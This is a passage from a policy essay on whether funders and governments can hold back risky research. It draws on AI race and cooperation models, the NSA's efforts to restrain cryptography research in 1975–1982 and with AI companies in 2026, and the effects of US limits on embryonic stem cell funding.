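Say the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16%, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. The agents are right on average, but the one who most overrates the project decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else who could have bid thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

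The hydrogen bomb is one example. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that US law after the Second World War treated whole categories of nuclear knowledge as "born secret", meaning classified by default. Probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. In 1979 the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

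As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Agents can first share information and see whether they still disagree. Or each agent can demand a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) so that they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

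Investors are a harder case than the agents in the model. They keep the profits and share any harm with everyone else, so an investor may go ahead even after correctly judging that the project is bad for the world. A vote among investors wouldn't fix that, because most of them could have the same incentive.

### When joint refusal blocks good research

If every funder has to consent, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the same problem in reverse. If a good project has a true value of +1 and any of 20 funders can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 97%. Their real-world example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

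An agreement among funders to refuse certain research can stop valuable work even if it doesn't give each of them a veto. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone most contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites this concession to argue that acting alone has usually turned out well.

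Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong. This is possible, but nobody has counted. They add that the vote could include people whom the decision affects, and that many members of the public might have supported Ellsberg. Finally, they suggest that scholars in the past may have deferred far too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone helped to correct this. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so there is less excessive deference to correct.

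The last reply seems the best of the three, but it depends on the field, and a young researcher who needs a grant may still be too deferential. For funders, much depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A funder that wrongly delays a useful project for a year can still pay for it afterwards, although people who needed the results will have waited, but one that wrongly pays for something that escapes or spreads may have no way to take it back. That favours joint refusal where the possible harm is irreversible and a delay would do little damage. It also favours narrow agreements that the parties review after a fixed time, and majority decisions over vetoes.

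### Racing and cutting corners

A company that thinks a project is dangerous may still go ahead because it expects a rival to do it anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the "enmity" between teams.

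In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and the team wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

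With μ and e both equal to 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. Removing one team lowers this to 75%, so even a refusal that ended one project would help only a little. Merging the five into two would lower the risk to 50%, and if those two also cared half as much about losing, it would fall to zero. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they suggest that reducing hostility can lower the risk more than removing a competitor.

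Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. In the same example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know exactly how capable they both are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

The model assumes that all teams have the same motives, so it can't show what happens when the most careful one drops out. That question matters a great deal to funders. The model also assumes a single winner, but so far frontier companies have kept overtaking one another.

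### What helps rivals cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, allows that a race between AI companies may have no end point. It treats safety as a possible collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means continuing to spend an acceptable amount on safety, and a company that does so can still compete in every other way.

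For example, suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If fines or lost customers reduce the 4 to 2, a company does better by being careful when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a careful company also gets 0.5 instead of 0 when the other cuts corners, perhaps because customers reward it, that threshold falls to one in three.

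Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats while others cooperate doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Some of these factors are missing at the frontier. When the leading companies are close together, saving a little time can change who is ahead, so companies have more to gain by cheating. National rules can make cheating less worthwhile, but Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, and countries might compete to attract them with looser rules. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

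Trust also depends on what companies can learn about one another. Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct. The finding that information makes a race more dangerous concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it doesn't rule out this openness. At least in principle, a company could let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how good its next model is.

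Industries that police themselves have a mixed record. US nuclear operators share good practice and accept inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. AI companies that agreed to hold back would also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

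De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, discuss three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by a community. A government can forbid a project or fine those who carry it out. Customers and insurers can make carelessness expensive if they can recognise it. The microbiologists of 1974 organised themselves before any law required it. De Neufville and Baum also distinguish situations where acting in the common interest is good for the individual from those where it isn't. In the first kind, people mostly need to know what the others will do, while in the second somebody has to change the rewards.

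Rules and funding conditions can push researchers towards safer work whether or not they want to do it. Baum's earlier paper, *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, argued that making them want to do it is at least as important, because their attitudes can decide whether the rules succeed. This is a partial answer to the LessWrong proposal, since a funder's refusal will achieve less if the researchers still believe in the project and look for money elsewhere.

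### Technologies that people held back

People have held back plenty of technologies despite these difficulties. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) lists nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified crops and various weapons among technologies that people slowed down, abandoned or were reluctant to adopt. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a similar argument in the 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. One of Grace's examples was human cloning, which scientists in many countries have barely pursued despite little coordination between their governments.

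The best numbers in Maas's review concern nuclear weapons. Of the 74 states that decided to build or use nuclear reactors, experts have at some time considered 69 potentially able to pursue a bomb. Ten built one, and another seven started a programme and gave it up. Maas attributes this restraint to a mix of norms, treaties, American pressure, controls on supplies and domestic politics. But a bomb programme needs rare materials and large plants, so it compares better with training a frontier model than with running an experiment on a few rented chips.

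Secret bioweapons programmes are closer to small-scale research, but even these ran into trouble in the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Some of the techniques were in the scientific literature, but much of the necessary skill was practical knowledge that nobody had written down. If the same is true of frontier AI, a company that takes over an abandoned project without its staff could need a long time to catch up.

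It is hard to say how much of this restraint anyone intended. Among the causes, Maas mentions public opposition, regulation aimed at other things and historical accident. Some voluntary efforts have also failed, including attempts between 2004 and 2007 to write guidelines for nanoparticles.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argue that governments should be able to halt frontier AI worldwide. Most plans for this rely on controlling compute, but Barnett and Scher warn that better methods could let people build dangerous systems with far fewer chips. They say "very little work" exists on what else could support a halt.

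Many of Barnett and Scher's open questions are about people. They ask whether funding, rules or social norms could discourage researchers from finding ways to train powerful models with less compute, and whether countries should change their immigration laws to attract and keep key experts. They also ask whether anyone could check, without invading experts' privacy, that they aren't doing dangerous work. They want historical studies of scientists who agreed to avoid certain research, such as former Soviet scientists who received incentives not to work on nuclear technology. They add that human experts may stop being a useful point of control if AI systems take over most of their work.

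### Six questions about any attempt at restraint

Whether a refusal will hold depends largely on the answers to six questions.

- How many parties could pay? If any one of them can pay alone, even a small chance of each saying yes adds up quickly.
- How much does the work cost? A high cost shortens the list of possible funders, unless one of them is rich enough not to need the others.
- How visible is the work? Funders and companies will find it hard to trust an agreement if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it.
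- How profitable would it be? The more a cheat stands to gain, the more trust or enforcement an agreement needs.
- How clearly can people define what they are refusing? A vague definition lets dangerous work through under another name and may stop useful work nearby.
- Do the field's own experts agree that the work is dangerous? If they do, funders who ask for advice will tend to get the same answer, and researchers will be less inclined to look for another funder.

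## Cryptography: a US agency asks researchers to hold back, 1975–1982 and 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has twice asked researchers outside government to hold back on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s it feared that university researchers would give other countries codes it couldn't break. In 2026 it was concerned that AI companies' models had found weaknesses in codes people already rely on.

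### Two agencies that could pay

In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography research. NSF's lawyers found no basis for such exclusive authority, according to an account written for the National Academies (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). A cryptographer who didn't want the NSA's money, or couldn't get it, could therefore apply to NSF.

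The next year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a paper setting out the principles that underlie modern cryptography. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no secret material. It still considered their technique classified, according to a declassified NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited NSF to ask for closer coordination. An NSF programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but warned that NSF would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. NSF kept the final decision on funding. It confirmed the arrangement in writing in November 1980, and its other divisions came to follow it informally.

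This kind of review only works if reviewers can tell from a proposal that the research will lead to a dangerous idea. The NSA had already approved an NSF application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to develop RSA, an encryption system, with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to the NSA history, Rivest's proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. By 2014 RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic.

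### Legal threats

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member called Joseph Meyer. He warned that the society and its authors might be prosecuted under arms export law if they went ahead with several cryptography talks that October. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

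Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, hoping to prevent a clash, but they wouldn't tell him. Any secret agency that wants voluntary restraint faces this difficulty, because a list of forbidden subjects would itself reveal something. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend Hellman in court, but pointed out that it couldn't go to prison for him. Two of Hellman's students followed the lawyer's advice and stood silently on the stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action.

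In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order, which threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar in the press, and the Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October.

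Inman asked an internal panel what to do about the spread of public cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the panel gave him three options: do nothing, ask for a new law, or seek voluntary compliance. Inman seems to have tried for a law first, modelled on the one that restricts atomic secrets. The NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration cared about academic freedom. Hellman thought such a law would not have worked anyway, since the First Amendment protects speech and researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

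### The Adleman and Rivest grants

The NSA could still try to influence who funded cryptography research. In September 1978 NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own small unclassified grants programme, so that the two agencies could divide the field between them. The NSA set one up but didn't make its first award until fiscal year 1982.

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about two new proposals, one from Adleman and one from Rivest. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the NSA about funding.

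The NSA had reasons to worry about even theoretical work. Governments use encryption machines for decades. Wallerstein notes that some American equipment still in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. A published idea could shorten the life of such equipment, or show a foreign government that its own codes were weak. But Wallerstein also saw a danger in too much secrecy, because American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications and needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage.

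The choice of funder mattered to the two researchers because the NSA could classify results and NSF could not. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would end up secret if the NSA paid for it. NSF approved his grant in December 1980, on the condition that he tell NSF about any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

When NSF proposed to fund Rivest, MIT objected to this wording as unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT negotiated a milder version, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. In April 1982 an executive order from President Reagan made grantees responsible for first judging whether their results were sensitive.

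So the NSA never got a joint refusal by both agencies to fund open work. It may have done better with military funders. According to the NSA's history, Inman secured a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate grants with the NSA. Outsiders can't tell how many projects this stopped, because agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal. The NSA also influenced national encryption standards, which companies were reluctant to depart from. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to accept a weaker version of the standard that banks would use.

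### Review before publication

With no new law expected, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from NSF. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They looked for a way to meet the NSA's concerns without unduly hampering research or free speech.

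The group first considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Under the plan they recommended, the NSA would consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would not have to take part, and could ignore the committee's advice.

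Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He opposed any restraint and argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that the voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government control. The secrecy order had given him good reason to be suspicious. But the compulsory system he feared did not follow, and the review did little obvious harm in its first years.

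By the time of Wallerstein's account, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and judged two sensitive. In both cases the authors and the agency reached a settlement that satisfied everyone. These figures cover only papers that authors chose to send, so they don't count any sensitive papers that bypassed the review.

The NSA itself was dissatisfied. It worried most that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, might get past review and do great damage, and it expected this risk to grow as companies drew more people into the field. It also disliked having to review papers that journals were already considering.

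Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could simply copy the system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused difficulty. The reviewing agency also used cryptography every day and had the skill to judge a paper, which is rarely true of government agencies in other fields.

The review lasted about a decade, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. By then the NSA had lost less foreign intelligence than Inman had feared, because few people outside governments bought strong encryption at first. After thieves had taken parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, Inman said he would now ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption to companies. Looking back, Hellman felt that ego had driven him during the dispute and that he should have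 tried harder to understand the other side.

### The request of 2026

In 2026 the companies went to the government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

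The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adding that the request had been made some weeks earlier and that neither side had confirmed it.

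The NSA's request followed a discovery that remains private, according to a Financial Times report relayed in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate danger. The discovery is separate from the research Anthropic published on 30 November. Anthropic had shown those papers to the government and to outside cryptographers beforehand, and the cryptographers found no practical threat to systems in use.

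On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the call. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

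OpenAI and Anthropic answered publicly on 5 December in a joint statement released by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new post-quantum standards were not affected. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

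The companies did not announce a pause, and they justified testing as a way to give defenders time. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that this appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. They may have stopped some of the work while still testing each new model before release, which would be consistent with both sides' public statements.

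### Whether a pause would help

The joint statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026), which Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published the day before. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She also accepts that researchers should delay disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, so that others have time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave them less sure which codes are safe. And mathematical discoveries won't be confined to one country or a few AI companies, so adversaries may make them anyway. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

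The first argument for the NSA's request is that research can't be stolen if nobody has done it. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they are able to. Better encryption will protect new messages but not the copies already taken, which stay secret only as long as nobody who holds them learns how to read them. Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer this problem, because even a short delay could help if some of the secrets lose their value with time.

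The length of the delay from a pause depends on how far behind everyone else is. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a pause by the leading American companies might gain about a few months, or less if researchers elsewhere find another route. Replacing the world's encryption takes years. Officials in the US and elsewhere are aiming for 2031, though OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A few months would help organisations that are already well advanced but do little for the slowest.

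The NSA and the companies disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. The NSA reportedly wanted a small team to continue the work, and the companies say they have limited who can see the results. They probably still disagree about how much testing should continue and how closely the NSA should oversee it. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from knowing about weaknesses that others are unaware of. Its public push for upgrades is evidence against that motive, since upgrades would shut out the NSA too.

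Secrecy also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumours that AI had broken encryption spread for days before anyone published anything, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Some critics blamed Anthropic for holding back papers that turned out to be harmless. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead blames overexcited commentary and thinks people should have waited for an orderly disclosure. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the outside cryptographers who assessed the papers want AI companies to share more, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into the attacks. Sharing this would be difficult for a small team working closely with the NSA.

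### What the agency could offer or threaten

In 1980 the NSA's main offer was a grant, and Adleman could refuse it because NSF would fund his work instead. A company with Anthropic's cash reserves doesn't need a grant, but the NSA can offer such companies expertise. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most capable models and deal with an encryption crisis. The government can also reassure the public on the companies' behalf, and the White House circulated the joint statement as soon as it appeared.

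The threats have changed more. The threat of prosecution frightened Hellman's students, but the government never tested the arms export law against them in court, and it withdrew both secrecy orders within months once newspapers took an interest. All these threats were meant to prevent disclosure, which was hardly in dispute in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic did not want to publish the weaknesses.

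The companies do want to release new models, because that is how they make money. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models or the legal authority. If the report is right, officials now have more power over a frontier company than Inman had over a professor, and most of it is out of public view, where the press can't help the researchers as it did in 1978. No one has reported that anyone tied a model's approval to the cryptography request. But Caputo and colleagues report that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly reminded the companies of their promise to act responsibly in what he called the "historic White House Accord".

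The NSA had fewer parties to persuade than in 1980 because so few companies were at the frontier, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing how AI developers might slow down together. But the companies' customers can also use the models to work on cryptography, so a pause by the companies' own researchers would not be enough without the new safeguards. The NSA also cannot delay a Chinese company's release of a model.

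## Embryonic stem cells: what happened when the US government limited its funding

Between August 2001 and March 2009, the same funding limit applied to every federal agency, so American researchers who studied human embryonic stem cells could not turn from one agency to another, as Adleman had. Within a few years, many of them found money elsewhere.

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Biologists wanted to use them to study early development, and hoped eventually to grow replacement tissue for patients. But extracting the cells destroys the embryo, which many people regard as killing a human being. Scientists can keep the extracted cells dividing for years as a "cell line" and send samples to colleagues, who therefore don't need to destroy another embryo.

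James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Geron, a biotechnology company, helped pay for the work because Congress had barred federal funding in 1995 for research that creates or destroys embryos. The Clinton administration's lawyers concluded that the cells were not embryos, so federal grants could pay for research on cell lines that somebody else had derived. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited proposals in August 2000. It had not awarded any grants by the time George W. Bush became president and put the process on hold.

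### The August 2001 policy

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal agencies could fund research on existing cell lines, but not on lines derived later. Companies, donors and state governments could still fund any research the law allowed. Bush's stated reason was that taxpayers' money should not encourage people to destroy more embryos. As Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells*, the policy also opened the way for the first federal grants in the field, so it was less strict than some scientists had feared.

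Bush said more than 60 lines existed, but a few years later laboratories could order only about 22 of them. Most of the old lines had also grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them less useful for treating patients.

The policy made it expensive to combine federal and private money. A federal grant can pay for incubators, microscopes and technicians as well as the experiment, so a scientist who grew a new line in a federally funded incubator would have been spending federal money on it. Scientists with federal grants who also worked on new lines therefore had to keep two physically separate laboratories, with separate accounts. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that the extra work took time and resources from other things and that he was limiting his effort in the field.

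President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, and NIH approved the first of the newer lines that December. Congress's ban remains in force, so federal grants can't pay for destroying embryos to make new lines.

### Who paid instead

NIH and other federal agencies spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, out of about $550 million for all stem cell research. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement, though nobody kept full records. Several universities and hospitals received pledges of more than $10 million each. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004. By 2006 the institute had about $50 million from donors, and it kept its embryonic work apart from federally funded research.

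The largest sum came from California. In November 2004, 59% of its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. That averages about $300 million a year, more than twelve times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, although California's money also paid for other stem cell work and for buildings. Opponents sued, and the state couldn't sell the bonds until 2007, so its stem cell agency made its first grants with stopgap loans. Voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020.

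New Jersey became the first state to award research grants, in December 2005. Earlier that year, Connecticut had promised $100 million over ten years, and in 2007 New York promised $600 million over eleven years. But Furman and colleagues note that researchers had received only a small part of the states' money by 2007. A few states restricted the research instead, and Louisiana banned all research that destroys embryos.

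Scientists could also work with partners abroad. Britain, Israel, Sweden, Singapore, South Korea, China and Japan all had more permissive rules, and Britain opened a national stem cell bank in 2004. Germany let its researchers use existing lines but not derive new ones, while Italy, Austria and Ireland allowed neither. Even the permissive countries had less money to offer than the US. Some of the foreign progress that worried Americans was also fraudulent, and in January 2006 *Science* retracted two celebrated papers by the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk.

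### How far American research fell behind

In *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) identified 132 papers, published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, on research that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. For 2002 to 2004, they compared 32 papers by American teams with 53 by foreign teams and 23 by international collaborations. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average. American institutions also kept joining the field, making up 32 of the 74 that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004.

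These counts don't establish that the funding limit caused the gap, because foreign teams might have published more than American ones even without it. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines that NIH had not approved. Even if all 19 came from abroad, most of the foreign papers used cells that an American could have studied with a federal grant.

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They started from 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which NIH had listed in a report just before Bush's announcement, and counted how many papers cited them each year until 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields were fashionable, and American scientists had made breakthroughs in both in 1998, but the 2001 policy did not cover RNA interference. Few laboratories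 could easily switch from one field to the other.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how American output changed relative to foreign output in stem cells with how it changed in RNA interference. Suppose that before the policy, American authors wrote 100 citing papers for every 100 by foreign authors in both fields. If the American figure then fell to 60 for stem cells and 80 for RNA interference, the estimated shortfall would be 25%, because 60 is a quarter less than 80. The fall from 100 to 80 is left out of the estimate because it also happened in RNA interference, which the policy didn't affect.

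| Period | Estimated US shortfall in papers building on the stem cell discoveries |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

The shortfall was worst in 2003, and Furman and colleagues found that by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers with only American authors fell the most. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dropped in 2001 but showed no clear effect after that.

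Private donors and foreign partners are more likely to explain the start of this recovery than California's billions, because the recovery began in 2004, before any state had awarded a research grant. Interviews by Furman and colleagues support this. They also suggest that the leading universities did better because they could raise private money and build second laboratories, though even they needed a few years to do it.

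The recovery may not have lasted. DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012), in *The Race Is On*, found that American teams' publication rate slowed relative to foreign teams' between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the last year, even though Obama had lifted the limit by then. Other countries had probably built up enough skill and equipment to stay ahead.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

A fall in American output and a rise in foreign output look the same in these estimates. Britain, Israel and several Asian governments were increasing their support for stem cell research, and some of them hoped to overtake the US. Part of the measured shortfall could therefore come from foreign growth that would have happened anyway. RNA interference is a good comparison only if foreign governments would have treated the two fields alike without the US limits.

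The August announcement also can't easily explain the large shortfall in 2001. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the announcement could hardly have halved that year's output. They think the disputed presidential election and the frozen grant process had already discouraged researchers. If they are right, uncertainty about the rules caused some of the shortfall, and the estimates can't separate its effect from that of the rules.

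The result also depends on the comparison field. Using ordinary papers from the same journals gave similar results, but using other kinds of stem cell research showed a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. The policy may have affected that field as well, though, because scientists could move from embryonic cells to other stem cells.

The number of papers doesn't measure how many embryos scientists destroyed or how many treatments patients had to wait for. Counting citations to papers from before the policy also misses research that didn't build on those papers.

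### Failure or success

One reading is that the limit failed because the work moved elsewhere. Researchers found other funders, and the US lost ground for a few years to countries with looser rules. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the limit increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to pay. That is plausible for California, whose voters were told that the federal government was holding back research that could lead to cures. But nobody knows how much NIH would have spent without the limit.

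On the other reading, the limit did what Bush had said it would, because federal taxpayers did not pay for research on newly derived lines for more than seven years. People who believe that destroying an embryo is wrong have a reason not to pay for it, even if somebody else will. Supporters of the limit also felt vindicated in 2007, when Thomson's team and a Japanese team under Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed adult human cells to behave much like embryonic ones, although nobody has shown that the limit sped up that discovery.

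The second reading is right about federal spending, but Bush also wanted to avoid encouraging the destruction of embryos, and the policy's record on that aim is much weaker. State taxpayers, including Californians who had voted against the state funding, paid for some of the research that federal taxpayers did not have to fund.

Only the first reading matters to someone who wants to stop research because its results are dangerous, and it is discouraging. The limit delayed much of the American work by about three years but did not prevent it. However, the conditions were unusually bad for stopping research by refusing to fund it. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a restriction most when they find the field exciting, disagree with the reasons for the restriction and have other possible funders, and all three were true here.

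### Embryo editing

Congress's ban on federal funding also covers most experiments that change the DNA of human embryos. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing embryos with a newer, more precise method called base editing. The funding came from a research institute in Prague, a Korean fund, an American stem cell charity and the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Chinese researchers had used the same method on embryos since 2017. The funding ban may have delayed the American work, but it is hard to say by how much, because American academics had also informally agreed to hold back.

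Private companies are now joining in. Fortune (2025) reports that Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced its launch in 2025, has raised about $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. In New York, Cathy Tie's company Origin Genomics is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Nucleus Genomics, which sells predictions of embryos' future health, height and intelligence, will support the next stage of Egli's research, according to Zimmer (2026) in The New York Times.

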